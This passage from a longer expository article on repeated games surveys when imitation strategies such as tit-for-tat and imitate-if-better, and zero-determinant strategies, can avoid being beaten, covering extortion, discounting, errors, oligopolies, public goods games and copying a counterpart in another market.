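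The earlier game, in which a fourth action beats rock, paper and scissors by 1, has a strongest action but no weakest one, so Ueda's theorem gives no way to equalize the payoffs. But an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors can serve as the weakest action, because on average it breaks even against those three and loses to the fourth. The player can choose the fourth action whenever the opponent has just played it, and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. This is tit-for-tat with a mixture in place of the weaker action, and it limits the opponent's expected total lead to 1.

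Dimou and McAvoy also show that a longer memory would not give a player more control. If any strategy can enforce a relation, then so can one that switches between two fixed mixtures. The player chooses the probability of each mixture based on the opponent's last action and the player's own probabilities in the last round. Linear programming can quickly check whether a relation is enforceable.

Their proofs also add up changes in a weight, which they call an "enforcement potential". For tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, the weight is 0 for cooperation and −5 for defection, the negative of each action's strength. It depends on only one player's action, so it is not a potential in Monderer and Shapley's sense.

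### Fixing the opponent's payoff

The order of strength matters when a player wants equal payoffs because the player is then controlling the gap between them. Other zero-determinant strategies control quantities that depend on how much the players earn, so the order doesn't determine whether those strategies exist. For example, an equalizer strategy fixes the opponent's average payoff at some number r. By Ueda's theorem, this requires one action that always gives the opponent at least r and another that always gives the opponent at most r.

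In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the opponent 3 or 5, and defecting gives the opponent 0 or 1. The player can therefore fix the opponent's average anywhere from 1 to 3. To fix it at 2, Ueda's construction has the player cooperate with these probabilities:

| Player's last action | Opponent's last action | Opponent's payoff | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 2/3 |
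| Cooperate | Defect | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 2/3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1/3 |

The 2026 bound keeps the opponent's expected total payoff within 3 of twice the number of rounds, however long they play. Ueda checked this with a million simulated games against an opponent who chose at random after an opening round of mutual cooperation. In this case, the expected total settles at about 1.7 above twice the number of rounds.

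The duopoly shows that this kind of control has little to do with strength. Suppose the two firms choose whole-number quantities from 0 to 12. Every quantity has a strength, so either firm can force equal profits. But the only average profit a firm can impose on its rival is zero. The rival can always earn zero by producing nothing, so none of the firm's quantities guarantees the rival a positive profit or a loss. To impose zero, the firm uses a quantity of 12, against which the rival can't make a profit, and a quantity of 0, against which it can't make a loss.

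Dimou and McAvoy give a general limit on using an equalizer to punish. A player can't fix the opponent's average payoff below what the opponent could guarantee in a single round with the best mixture of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 1, which the opponent can secure by defecting.

Fixing one's own payoff is harder, and Press and Dyson found that it is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma. Ueda's theorem explains why. To fix their payoff at r, a player needs one action that always earns at least r and another that always earns at most r. Cooperating earns 3 or 0, and defecting earns 5 or 1. Defecting always earns at least r only if r is at most 1, but cooperating always earns at most r only if r is at least 3. If the actions swap roles, r must be at most 0 and at least 5, which is also impossible.

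### Extortion

With an extortionate strategy, a player takes a larger share of whatever the two players earn above the payoff for mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma with an extortion factor of 3, the player forces

own average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1).

The theorem's condition holds because defecting always puts the player at or above this target and cooperating always puts the player below it. In one such strategy, the player cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection.

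The opponent's best response is to cooperate in every round, which earns the opponent about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73. The opponent can reduce the extortioner's payoff by cooperating less, but this also reduces the opponent's own. A higher extortion factor isn't always better for the extortioner, since it gives the opponent less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows, the opponent's best possible average payoff falls towards 1, the payoff each player gets from mutual defection.

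Press and Dyson tested whether an opponent who knows nothing about the extortioner's strategy would learn to cooperate. They simulated opponents who repeatedly made small changes to their own strategy that raised their payoff, against an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and earned about 1.59, while the extortioner earned 3.94. They didn't prove that this always happens. An opponent who understands the situation might instead refuse to cooperate, hoping the extortioner will settle for a smaller share.

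Tit-for-tat is the member of this family with an extortion factor of 1. The opponent still does best by cooperating, but both players then earn 3. Generous strategies use the mutual-cooperation payoff as the baseline instead of the mutual-defection payoff. With a factor of 3, a generous player falls short of that baseline by three times as much as the opponent does.

### When control costs something or the game keeps changing

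A zero-determinant strategy has to match B exactly after every possible round, so a small change in the payoffs can undo it. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) adds a cost for acting against one's own values and proves that zero-determinant strategies then no longer exist. A player can't force an exact relation between the average payoffs, but can still keep a chosen combination of them above or below zero. For example, one player can hold the other's average below a given level, or earn more than the other.

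*On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (Nakamura and Ueda, 2026) studies two games that alternate from round to round. Their average payoffs form a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, but neither game has to be symmetric or a prisoner's dilemma. The paper shows that a fair zero-determinant strategy may not exist in this setting, and that tit-for-tat may not be one.

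Tit-for-tat can fail when mutual cooperation gives one player 4 and the other 2, the player who gets 4 alternates each round, and the other payoffs are the usual ones. The opponent can cooperate for two rounds and then defect for two, timed so that mutual cooperation occurs only in rounds when it gives the opponent 4.

| Round | Mutual cooperation favours | Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Opponent's payoff | Tit-for-tat's payoff |
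|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tit-for-tat | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | opponent | cooperates | cooperates | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | tit-for-tat | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | opponent | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |

The opponent gains 2 every four rounds and can repeat this forever. Unlike in an ordinary symmetric game, two players who choose the same action here can earn different payoffs, so a player can match the opponent's actions one round later and still fall behind.

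## Do the results survive mistakes, discounting and unequal players?

Most results on copying assume that later rounds count as much as earlier ones, that nobody makes mistakes, and that both players face the same payoffs in every round. When one of these assumptions fails, a tit-for-tat player's payoff usually no longer exactly equals the opponent's. In a symmetric game with an exact potential, the difference is often small.

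### Discounting

Suppose a payoff counts d times as much as the same payoff one round earlier, where d is between 0 and 1. A player's discounted average is the sum of these weighted payoffs multiplied by 1 − d, so earning 3 in every round gives an average of 3.

In a potential game, let F be the discounted average strength of the opponent's actions. Tit-for-tat plays its own first action, y₁, and then each of the opponent's actions one round late, when it counts d times as much. The average strength of tit-for-tat's actions is therefore (1 − d)f(y₁) + dF, and

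opponent's average lead = F − (1 − d)f(y₁) − dF = (1 − d)[F − f(y₁)].

With discount factor d, an opponent's discounted average payoff can exceed tit-for-tat's by at most 1 − d times the range of the strengths. The same limit holds for imitate-if-better, because its next action is always at least as strong as the opponent's last one. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the strengths differ by 5, the limit is 0.5 for d = 0.9 and 0.05 for d = 0.99. An opponent who always defects reaches this limit if tit-for-tat starts by cooperating.

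No strategy can force exactly equal discounted payoffs in the dilemma, however much the player remembers. If the player might cooperate in the first round, an opponent who always defects can get ahead and stay ahead. If the player is certain to defect in the first round, an opponent who always cooperates falls behind and never catches up. The same argument, with the strongest and weakest actions in place of defection and cooperation, works in every potential game whose actions aren't all equally strong.

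The discount factor can also represent the probability that the game continues for another round. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, identified which exact relations between payoffs a player can still force in the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, the continuation probability must be at least 1/2 for an equalizer strategy and above 1/2 for extortionate and generous strategies. Even then, the extortion or generosity factor must stay above 1, the value at which payoffs would be equal.

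| Continuation probability | Average number of rounds | Largest average lead over tit-for-tat | Smallest factor a player can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

Ichinose and Masuda also prove that the only memory-one strategies that force a linear relation between the players' payoffs are zero-determinant strategies and those that cooperate with a fixed probability in every round. With the usual payoffs, tit-for-tat is neither when players discount future rounds. A player must therefore choose between an exact relation that favours one side and payoffs that are only approximately equal.

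Opponents can still exploit tit-for-tat in games without a potential when future payoffs are discounted. In the game with actions A, B and C, if d = 0.99 and the tit-for-tat player opens with B, an opponent who repeats C, A, B leads by about 2.7 a round. Against imitate-if-better, no opponent can lead by more than 0.1.

### Mistakes

Now suppose players don't discount, but in each round tit-for-tat has a probability e of playing a random action instead of copying. In a potential game, the strengths of the copied actions still cancel, except when a mistake replaces one of them. The opponent's long-run lead per round is

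e × (average strength of the opponent's actions − average strength of all actions).

An opponent does best by always playing the strongest action. In the prisoner's dilemma with e = 0.01, this adds 0.01 × (5 − 2.5) = 0.025 a round to the opponent's lead. The lead now grows without limit, reaching about 25 after a thousand rounds, so tit-for-tat is no longer essentially unbeatable. But any player who makes such mistakes falls behind this opponent by at least as much, even if the player always means to play the strongest action too.

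The formula resembles the one for discounting because each mistake acts like a new start with a random first action. The same reasoning limits the opponent's lead over imitate-if-better in any finite game with an order of strength. Between mistakes, the opponent can gain at most the largest total lead possible without mistakes, so the long-run lead per round is at most that total times e, the chance of a mistake. In the game where imitate-if-better can fall 20 behind, a 1% chance of a mistake makes it fall behind by at most 0.2 a round on average.

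Mistakes can do much more damage to the players' payoffs. Two tit-for-tat players who start the dilemma by cooperating would each earn 3 in every round if they made no mistakes. With mistakes, each player copies the other's last action except when a random action replaces it, so in the long run all four outcomes are equally likely. Both players then average 2.25 per round, however rare the mistakes are.

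### Misread actions

Players may also misread what the opponent did. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) studies a dilemma in which each player sees a signal of the other's action, and payoffs depend on the player's own action and that signal. Without errors, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5.

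If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, an opponent who always defects averages 0.27 against tit-for-tat's 0.10, and one who always cooperates averages 0.73 against tit-for-tat's 0.90. The gap is 0.17 in both cases. Averaging over the errors reduces the difference in strength between defection and cooperation from 2 to 1.7, and tit-for-tat plays the wrong action a tenth of the time, so neither player can lead by more than 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17.

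Tit-for-tat still forces a linear relation in this example, though not equality, but only because the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same sum as the two payoffs when only one player defects. With the usual payoffs, these sums are 4 and 5, and tit-for-tat forces no linear relation once players misread each other.

*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) combines errors with discounting. The table gives the smallest factor a player can force when the expected payoffs, after allowing for errors, are 1, 0, 1.5 and −0.5.

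| Discount factor | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | 1.97 | 3.97 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 1.57 | 2.57 | 5.73 | none possible |

In this game, a 10% error rate has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.8. A signal that is wrong 10% of the time is equivalent to one that is correct 80% of the time and a coin toss otherwise, so a fifth of the time the player's reply doesn't depend on what the opponent did.

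These limits apply to strategies that use only the last round. A player who doesn't discount, remembers every signal and knows the error rate can estimate the opponent's total lead, then defect when the estimate is positive and cooperate otherwise. The error in the estimate typically grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the opponent's average lead per round still goes to zero.

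### Unequal players

When players have different payoffs, the same action can have a different strength for each of them. Suppose the two firms in the duopoly choose whole-number quantities from 0 to 12, and the rival can produce each unit for 1 less. The firm earns x(12 − x − y) and the rival earns y(13 − x − y), so the rival's lead is

(13y − y²) − (12x − x²).

The game still has an exact potential, and each firm's quantities still have strengths, but on a different scale for each firm. If the firm plays tit-for-tat, copying cancels the effect of the firms' choices but not the rival's cost advantage, so the rival's long-run lead per round equals its average quantity. For example, a rival that always produces 4 earns 20 a round while the firm earns 16.

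No other strategy would let the firm equalize profits. A quantity of 6 has a strength of 42 for the rival, while the firm's strongest quantity has a strength of 36, so the rival can lead by at least 6 in every round by producing 6. But the rival can force equal profits, because it has the two actions that Ueda's theorem requires. It never trails when it produces 6, and it never leads when it produces nothing.

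### Payoffs that change from round to round

If the cost advantage alternates between the firms every round, tit-for-tat equalizes profits again. The firm playing tit-for-tat copies each of its rival's quantities one round later, when it has the costs the rival had, so the strengths cancel even though there are two scales.

The same thing happens in the alternating prisoner's dilemma that Nakamura and Ueda study. They prove that tit-for-tat equalizes payoffs there exactly when, for both players,

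mutual cooperation payoff + mutual defection payoff − lone defector's payoff − lone cooperator's payoff

has the same value. This is also the condition for each of the two games to have an exact potential. In the earlier example, where mutual cooperation pays one player 4 and the other 2, the values are 0 and −2. The difference of 2 is what the opponent gains every four rounds.

Their construction gives a fair zero-determinant strategy for that example. The player follows tit-for-tat with two exceptions:

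- After defecting alone in a round when mutual cooperation would have paid the player 4, the player cooperates with probability 5/7 instead of for certain.
- After cooperating alone in a round when mutual cooperation would have paid the opponent 4, the player cooperates with probability 2/5 instead of defecting for certain.

If mutual cooperation gives the two players 6 and 0 instead of 4 and 2, no fair zero-determinant strategy exists. In a round when the player would get the 6, cooperating against a cooperator gives a lead of 6, while defecting gives a lead of only 5. But defecting is still better against a defector, so neither action is stronger against both.

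An order of action strength is enough if the payoffs change between rounds but each game is a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone defector earns 5 more than the cooperator in odd rounds and 2 more in even rounds. Against a tit-for-tat player who starts by cooperating, an opponent who defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones comes out 3 ahead every two rounds. The player can equalize payoffs by switching actions with probability 1 after a payoff gap of 5 and with probability 2/5 after a gap of 2. Nakamura and Ueda note that fair strategies always exist in games like this, even when the players' actions determine which dilemma comes next.

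### Mixtures that the opponent can see

In *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, Ueda and Fujita (2025) let players choose mixtures of actions and see each other's mixtures. They think of each player as a population whose members choose different actions.

In a potential game, a mixture's strength is the average strength of its actions, so tit-for-tat can copy mixtures with the same guarantee on expected payoffs. Without a potential, an order of the actions may not extend to mixtures. Suppose four actions are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4 from strongest to weakest, and each beats every weaker action by 1, except that 1 beats 2 by 5 and 3 beats 4 by 5. An equal mixture of 1 and 4 beats 2 by 2 on average, 2 beats 3 by 1, and 3 beats the mixture by 2 on average. This cycle lets an opponent exploit a player who copies winning mixtures, even though there is no cycle among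 the actions alone.

Mixtures also give a player more control. Ueda and Fujita prove that a player who can mix can still force any relation that single actions can force, and they give a three-action game in which a player can fix the opponent's average payoff at zero only by mixing. Under one mixture the opponent never gets more than zero, and under another the opponent never gets less, but no single action guarantees either limit. Because the actions in this game have an order, a player can still equalize payoffs without mixing.

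### Acting against one's values

In the game that Liu and colleagues study, each player privately values either cooperation or defection and loses some payoff for acting against that value. The loss depends only on the player's own behaviour and value, so each combination of the two still has a strength, equal to the behaviour's usual strength minus any loss. The opponent can copy the behaviour without seeing the value.

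Even so, a tit-for-tat player who adopts each copied action as their own value never incurs the cost. The strengths of the copied behaviour cancel as before, and any cost the opponent incurs lowers only the opponent's payoff. The opponent's long-run average therefore can't be higher than the tit-for-tat player's, though it may be lower.

Liu and colleagues' claims about one-sided control are too strong. In one example, cooperating against one's values lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, defecting against them lowers it by 2, and the usual payoffs otherwise apply. They say their strategy keeps the opponent's average payoff below 1 whatever the opponent does, and they illustrate this with 10,000 randomly chosen opponents. But an opponent who always defects and values defection earns at least 1 in every round against any strategy. An opponent who always cooperates and values cooperation averages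 1.01 against their strategy, because the player then cooperates about 33.7% of the time. No opponent can average more than 1.01 against it.

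## What changes with more players, or when the person copied is in another group?

With two or more opponents, a player following the rule "copy the opponent" has to decide which one to copy. The opponents can also help each other. For example, one can take a loss so that another gets ahead.

### Which opponent to copy

The problem appears in a public goods game in which three players each decide whether to contribute. Each contribution takes 2 from the contributor's payoff and adds 1 to every player's payoff, including the contributor's.

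| Number of contributors | Payoff to a contributor | Payoff to a non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

All three players earn more if everyone contributes than if nobody does, but contributing always lowers a player's own payoff by 1. In any round, a non-contributor earns 2 more than a contributor.

Suppose one opponent always contributes and the other never does. A player who copies the first opponent contributes and earns 0 in every round, while the second opponent earns 2. A player who contributes whenever at least one opponent did so last round does no better. One who contributes only if both opponents did so last round stops after the first round and never falls more than 2 behind the second opponent. All three rules are the same as tit-for-tat when there is one opponent, but only the last protects a player from both opponents when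 there are two.

### A list for any number of players

In 2023 Ueda described a class of games in which a player can be safe from every opponent at once. He assumes that the game is totally symmetric, meaning that all players have the same actions and that rearranging the actions among the players rearranges the payoffs in the same way. He calls such a game unexploitable if every set of actions contains at least one safe action, meaning that a player who uses it never gets a lower payoff than any opponent, as long as the opponents also choose from the set.

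With two players, a game is unexploitable exactly when it has no rock-paper-scissors cycle. With more players, the condition produces a list of actions as before. The first action is safe within the full set, the second is safe among those remaining, and so on. In the public goods game, not contributing comes first and contributing second.

In any round, whoever plays the action highest on the list earns at least as much as everyone else. This is because that action was safe among those still available when it was placed on the list, which included all the others played in that round. The other players' earnings may not follow the order of the list. For example, if three players choose the first, second and third actions, the one who chose the third may earn more than the one who chose the second.

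### Why copying the best-paid opponent works

With several opponents, an imitate-if-better player compares its payoff with that of the most successful opponent. If several opponents tie for the highest payoff, the player picks one of them at random.

Ueda proves that this rule is unbeatable in every unexploitable game. His proof follows the actions that the opponents play infinitely often, but a shorter argument exists. Suppose the imitator trails in some round. The strongest action in that round must be higher on the list than the imitator's, and whoever played it earned the highest payoff of any opponent. With N players, the imitator copies that action with probability at least 1/(N − 1). If there are L actions, L − 1 such moves in a row are enough to reach the top of the list, where the imitator never trails again. At any point, the next L − 1 losses take the imitator to the top with probability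 at least (1/(N − 1)) to the power L − 1. The expected number of rounds in which the imitator trails is therefore bounded, whatever the opponents do, and no opponent can have a higher long-run average.

Choosing at random after a tie keeps the opponents from leading the imitator through the same cycle forever. Suppose the imitator plays the second action on the list, and the opponents play the first and third and tie for the lead. An imitator who always copied the third action in this situation would move down the list. The opponents could then use the second action to bring the imitator back up to it, and repeat the cycle. An imitator who chooses at random will sooner or later copy the first action instead.

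In the public goods game, an imitate-if-better player who starts by contributing is playing grim trigger, which means they stop contributing for good once someone else fails to contribute. If all three players use this strategy and start by contributing, each earns 1 in every round. A player who deviates by not contributing earns 2 in that round and at most 0 in every later round, so nobody can raise their long-run average by deviating.

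### Matching the best-paid opponent

By Ueda's 2022 theorem, a zero-determinant strategy can match the best-paid opponent if the player has one action with which that opponent never earns more than the player, and another with which that opponent never earns less. The first action on the list meets the first condition because a player using it never trails. The last action meets the second. If everyone plays it, they all earn the same. Otherwise, some opponent plays the strongest action used in that round and earns at least as much as the player.

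Ueda concludes that an unbeatable zero-determinant strategy exists in every unexploitable game, except the trivial ones in which all players always earn the same payoff. The strategy makes the player's long-run average payoff equal to the average of the highest payoff any opponent earned in each round, so no opponent can average more than the player.

In the public goods game, we can give contributing a weight of 0 and not contributing a weight of 2.

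| Player's last action | Did both opponents contribute? | Best-paid opponent's lead | Player's next action | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | yes | 0 | contribute | 0 |
| Contribute | no | 2 | do not contribute | 2 |
| Do not contribute | yes | −2 | contribute | −2 |
| Do not contribute | no | 0 | do not contribute | 0 |

The player contributes only if both opponents contributed last round, which is the version of tit-for-tat that protected the player earlier. The calculation gives this version without anyone having to choose which opponent to copy. The bound Ueda proved in 2026 holds for any number of players, so neither opponent can ever be more than 2 ahead of the player in total.

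A player can also earn much more than either opponent with this strategy. Suppose the opponents take turns contributing, one in each round. After the first round, the player never contributes and earns 1 every time, while each opponent alternates between 1 and −1 and averages 0. In each of these rounds the player earns as much as the higher-earning opponent, but that opponent changes from one round to the next.

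The strategy is less forgiving than ordinary tit-for-tat. Suppose all three players use it and only one fails to contribute in the first round. In the second round, that player contributes but the other two do not. From the third round on, nobody contributes. Two tit-for-tat players who started with different actions would keep swapping them.

### What happens in other games

If a game is exploitable, it has a set of actions, each of which the opponents can beat using other actions from the set. Because the players are interchangeable, the same opponent can play the winning action every time. The imitator copies that action, which is also in the set, so the opponents can beat it again.

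Ueda uses this argument to prove that imitate-if-better can be beaten in such games, but he also has to assume that players who choose different actions never earn the same payoff in a round. If two different actions can tie for the highest payoff, the opponents cannot tell in advance which one the imitator will copy. Ueda did not determine whether they can always beat the imitator despite this, so he has shown that his condition is sufficient for imitate-if-better to be unbeatable, but not that it is necessary. Both of his existence proofs also assume a finite number of actions.

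The condition is not necessary for the zero-determinant strategy, because only the strongest and weakest actions matter. The actions between them can form a cycle, as in the two-player example that added two actions to rock-paper-scissors.

### Why a potential is no longer enough

Every finite two-player symmetric game with an exact potential has an order of strength. Ueda wrote in 2023 that the relation between potential games and unexploitable games was unclear with more than two players. Adding a third firm to the duopoly shows that a potential does not guarantee protection.

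Suppose three firms can each produce either 3 or 5, and each earns q(12 − Q), where q is its own output and Q is total output. The game still has an exact potential, as linear quantity competition does with any number of firms. An imitate-if-better firm starts at 5 and faces one rival that always produces 5 and another that always produces 3.

| Imitator's quantity | Margin | Imitator's profit | Profit of the rival producing 5 | Profit of the rival producing 3 | Imitator's next quantity |
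|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −5 | −5 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

These two rounds repeat forever. The imitator falls 2 further behind each rival every two rounds, even though neither rival changes its quantity. But with two players, imitate-if-better is essentially unbeatable in every symmetric game with two actions.

To see what has changed, compare two firms that produce x and y while the third produces z. The gap between the first two is

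(x − y)(12 − z − x − y) = [(12 − z)x − x²] − [(12 − z)y − y²].

The gap is still a difference between two numbers, one for each firm's quantity, but both numbers now depend on z. A quantity of 5 is stronger than 3 when the third firm produces 3, but weaker when the third firm produces 5. The imitator trails the rival that produces 3 in the first row of the table and the rival that produces 5 in the second row.

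The same thing can happen in any totally symmetric potential game with three players. The potential again cancels from the payoff gap between two of them, leaving a difference in strength, but the third player's action can determine which strengths apply. The imitator is like a player whose payoffs change from round to round, except that an opponent controls the changes.

A potential game is still unexploitable if the third player's action never reverses the order. In the public goods game, that action doesn't change the gaps either, because contributing always costs 2. The order is also fixed if each of the three firms can produce at most 4, because the margin is then never negative and a firm that produces more never earns less. This remains true if demand is curved and all firms have the same constant unit cost, even though such a game usually has no exact potential. So with three players,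 being a potential game is neither necessary nor sufficient for being unexploitable.

Duersch and colleagues warned in 2010 that two sophisticated rivals could exploit an imitator in a three-firm market. In their example, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to produce.

| Round | Imitator's quantity | First rival's quantity | Second rival's quantity | Imitator's profit | First rival's profit | Second rival's profit |
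|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 0 | 68 | −11.25 | 0 | −34 |
| 3 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 68 | 0 | −11.25 | −34 | 0 |

Every second round, one rival floods the market and pushes the price just below cost. The other rival produces nothing and loses nothing, so the imitator copies it and leaves the market. The rivals then share the monopoly profit for a round. Over four rounds, each rival earns 1,991 and the imitator loses 22.5.

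The rivals have to coordinate and take turns at flooding the market. Duersch and colleagues note that the rivals can sustain this if each threatens to stop cooperating when the other misses its turn. Duersch and colleagues left it to future experiments to test whether less sophisticated opponents, such as ordinary people, can also beat an imitator. The smaller example with quantities of 3 and 5 suggests that rivals may not need much sophistication, since there they only have to keep their quantities unchanged.

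### Keeping level with the average rival

If the three firms can choose any whole-number quantity from 0 to 12, no quantity guarantees a firm at least as much profit as its best-paid rival. If the firm produces anything, one rival can push the price below cost by producing 12, while the other avoids the loss by producing nothing. If the firm produces nothing, its rivals can make a profit by producing a little. Ueda's existence theorem therefore rules out any zero-determinant strategy that matches the best-paid rival's payoff.

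Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025) show in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* that a firm can instead match the average of its rivals' profits. The strategy, which they call averagely unbeatable, switches between the maximum quantity and the competitive (Walras) quantity.

In the three-firm example, the Walras quantity is 4. If a firm produces 4 and its two rivals produce Y between them, its lead over the average rival is

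(4 − Y/2)(8 − Y) = (8 − Y)²/2,

which is never negative. If the firm produces the maximum of 12, the price never exceeds the cost and no rival produces more, so the firm never does better than the average rival. These are the two actions that a zero-determinant strategy needs. A quantity of 0, which never leads in the duopoly, would not do as the weak action here. Two rivals can produce more than 12 between them and both lose money, and the firm that produces nothing is then ahead.

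A firm that keeps up with its rivals' average profit can still fall behind one of them. Suppose it produces 4 while its two rivals produce 10 and 0. The margin is −2 per unit, so the firm loses 8, the first rival loses 20 and the second loses nothing. The firm is 2 ahead of the rivals' average but 8 behind the second rival.

Ueda and his coauthors also simulated rivals that learn, adapting their behaviour to raise their own payoffs. The strategy led a single learning rival to collude, but it failed when two rivals were learning. This is probably because the strategy ties the firm's profit only to the average of its rivals' profits, so each of two learners can still gain at the other's expense.

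### A counterpart in another market

A firm could copy a firm in the same position in a separate but identical market, instead of copying a rival. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler pointed out that output moves to the competitive level if firms copy their rivals, but to the Nash equilibrium if they copy their counterparts in other markets.

The original duopoly, with a competitive quantity of 6 and a Nash quantity of 4, shows why. Suppose all firms in two such markets produce 5, and one firm cuts its output to 4. Its profit rises from 10 to 12, but its rival's rises to 15. Copying within a market spreads changes that put a firm ahead of its rival, so a firm that compares itself with its rival will go back to 5. But its counterpart in the other market, which still earns 10, will copy the cut because it sees a firm in the same position earning 12. Copying between markets therefore spreads changes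 that raise a firm's own profit, even if they raise its rival's profit more.

Firms that choose best replies to their rivals also reach the Nash equilibrium. In *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025), firms switch between best replies and copying rivals, depending on which rule has earned more. All the firms end up using the same rule, but it can be either one, contrary to Schipper's conjecture that imitators would take over.

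*Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, revised 2026) is about whether someone who copies a counterpart can be sure of doing at least as well. In Ueda's example, Alice and Bob work for the same company. Alice decides how much apple juice to produce and Bob decides how much orange juice, and the two markets are almost identical. Alice copies Bob because she knows little about her market and wants to save effort, but she doesn't want him to outperform her.

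In the general version, two groups play the same game at the same time. The player belongs to one group, and the "friend" has the same role in the other. The game need not be symmetric, since the player and the friend don't play each other. Each has their own opponents, who may behave quite differently.

### Payoffs that opponents cannot change

Two players who choose the same action in one symmetric game earn the same payoff, but a player and a friend in separate games may not. Suppose both cooperate in separate prisoner's dilemmas, but the player's opponent always defects and the friend's always cooperates. The player earns 0 and the friend earns 3. A tit-for-tat player copies the friend's cooperation and falls 3 further behind in every round. An imitate-if-better player also falls 3 further behind each round, because the player is already using the friend's action.

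Copying can therefore be safe only if the payoff to each action is the same whatever the opponents do. Ueda calls a game with this property strongly payoff-monotonic for the player. Each action x then earns a fixed amount r(x), which serves as its strength. He proves that tit-for-tat and imitate-if-better are unbeatable against a friend in these games and no others.

The proof that both rules are essentially unbeatable uses the same cancellation as in an ordinary potential game, with r(x) in place of f(x). The cancellation limits the friend's total lead over either kind of imitator to r(friend's latest action) − r(player's first action).

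A zero-determinant strategy exists under a weaker condition. Ueda calls a game weakly payoff-monotonic if one action always earns the highest payoff in the game and another always earns the lowest, whatever the opponents do. The payoffs to all other actions can vary. He proves that a player can force the same long-run average payoff as the friend exactly when the game is weakly payoff-monotonic and its payoffs are not all equal. The table gives the player's payoffs in his example, where the player has four actions and the opponent has two.

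| Player's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the player and the friend both choose action 2, the player's opponent always plays B, and the friend's opponent always plays A. The player earns −1 and the friend earns 1. Both kinds of imitator stay with action 2 and lose by 2 in every round.

A player can avoid this problem by copying the friend's payoff rather than the friend's action, which is what tit-for-tat copies. The player chooses action 1 after a round in which the friend earned 1, and action 4 after a round in which the friend earned −1. These actions guarantee payoffs of 1 and −1, so from the second round on, the player earns what the friend earned one round earlier, and their long-run averages are equal.

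Ueda considers these conditions very restrictive. He calls the games "almost nonsense situations", because in both classes a player can get the highest payoff whatever the others do. Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the duopoly belongs to even the weaker class. In the dilemma, both actions earn more against a cooperator than against a defector. In the duopoly, a firm can guarantee itself a profit of zero by producing nothing, but no quantity guarantees the highest profit.

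### Exploring after a loss

An imitate-if-better player gets stuck on action 2 because copying the friend never leads to any other action. To remedy this, Ueda has the player explore occasionally. A player who earned less than the friend copies the friend's action with probability 1 − ε and chooses at random among all the actions with probability ε. A player who earned at least as much repeats their own action.

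This rule is unbeatable whenever one action, which Ueda calls autocratic, always earns the highest payoff in the game. The game doesn't also need an action with a guaranteed lowest payoff. After every loss, the player has a chance of at least ε divided by the number of actions of choosing the autocratic action. From then on, the player never earns less than the friend and so keeps playing it. The number of losing rounds is therefore finite with probability one, and the friend's average lead goes to zero.

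The total lead can still be large. With four actions and ε = 0.01, the player has at least a 1 in 400 chance of finding action 1 after each loss, so the player loses at most 400 rounds on average. Each loss adds 2 to the friend's lead, the largest one-round gap in this game, so the expected lead can approach 800.

More exploration lowers this limit. Ueda allows ε to be as high as 1, in which case the player picks a random action after every loss instead of copying the friend. The player then loses at most four rounds on average. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from exploration, though copying might still save time in practice if the friend is likely to know a good action.

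### Simulations of copying a friend

In Ueda's run of the four-action game, the friend always chose action 2 against an opponent who always played A, and so earned 1 in every round. The player's own opponent always played B. An imitate-if-better player who started with action 2 earned −1 in every round. An exploring imitator with ε = 0.01 caught up with the friend's average payoff, as did a player using a zero-determinant strategy. When the player started with action 1 or 3, all the strategies performed equally well, because both actions earn 1 against B and the player never had a reason to copy.

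He also simulated a strongly payoff-monotonic game whose three actions always yield 1, 0 and −1. The friend and both opponents chose their actions at random. Tit-for-tat's average payoff approached the friend's, while imitate-if-better did at least as well as the friend whichever action it started with.

Plain copying looks better in a larger simulation. The game has 27 actions, one for each way of assigning payoffs of 1, 0 or −1 to the opponent's three possible actions. Neither the player nor the friend knows the payoffs at first. The friend learns by trial and error, usually choosing the action with the highest estimated payoff and picking one at random 1% of the time. Both begin with the worst action and play 100,000 rounds.

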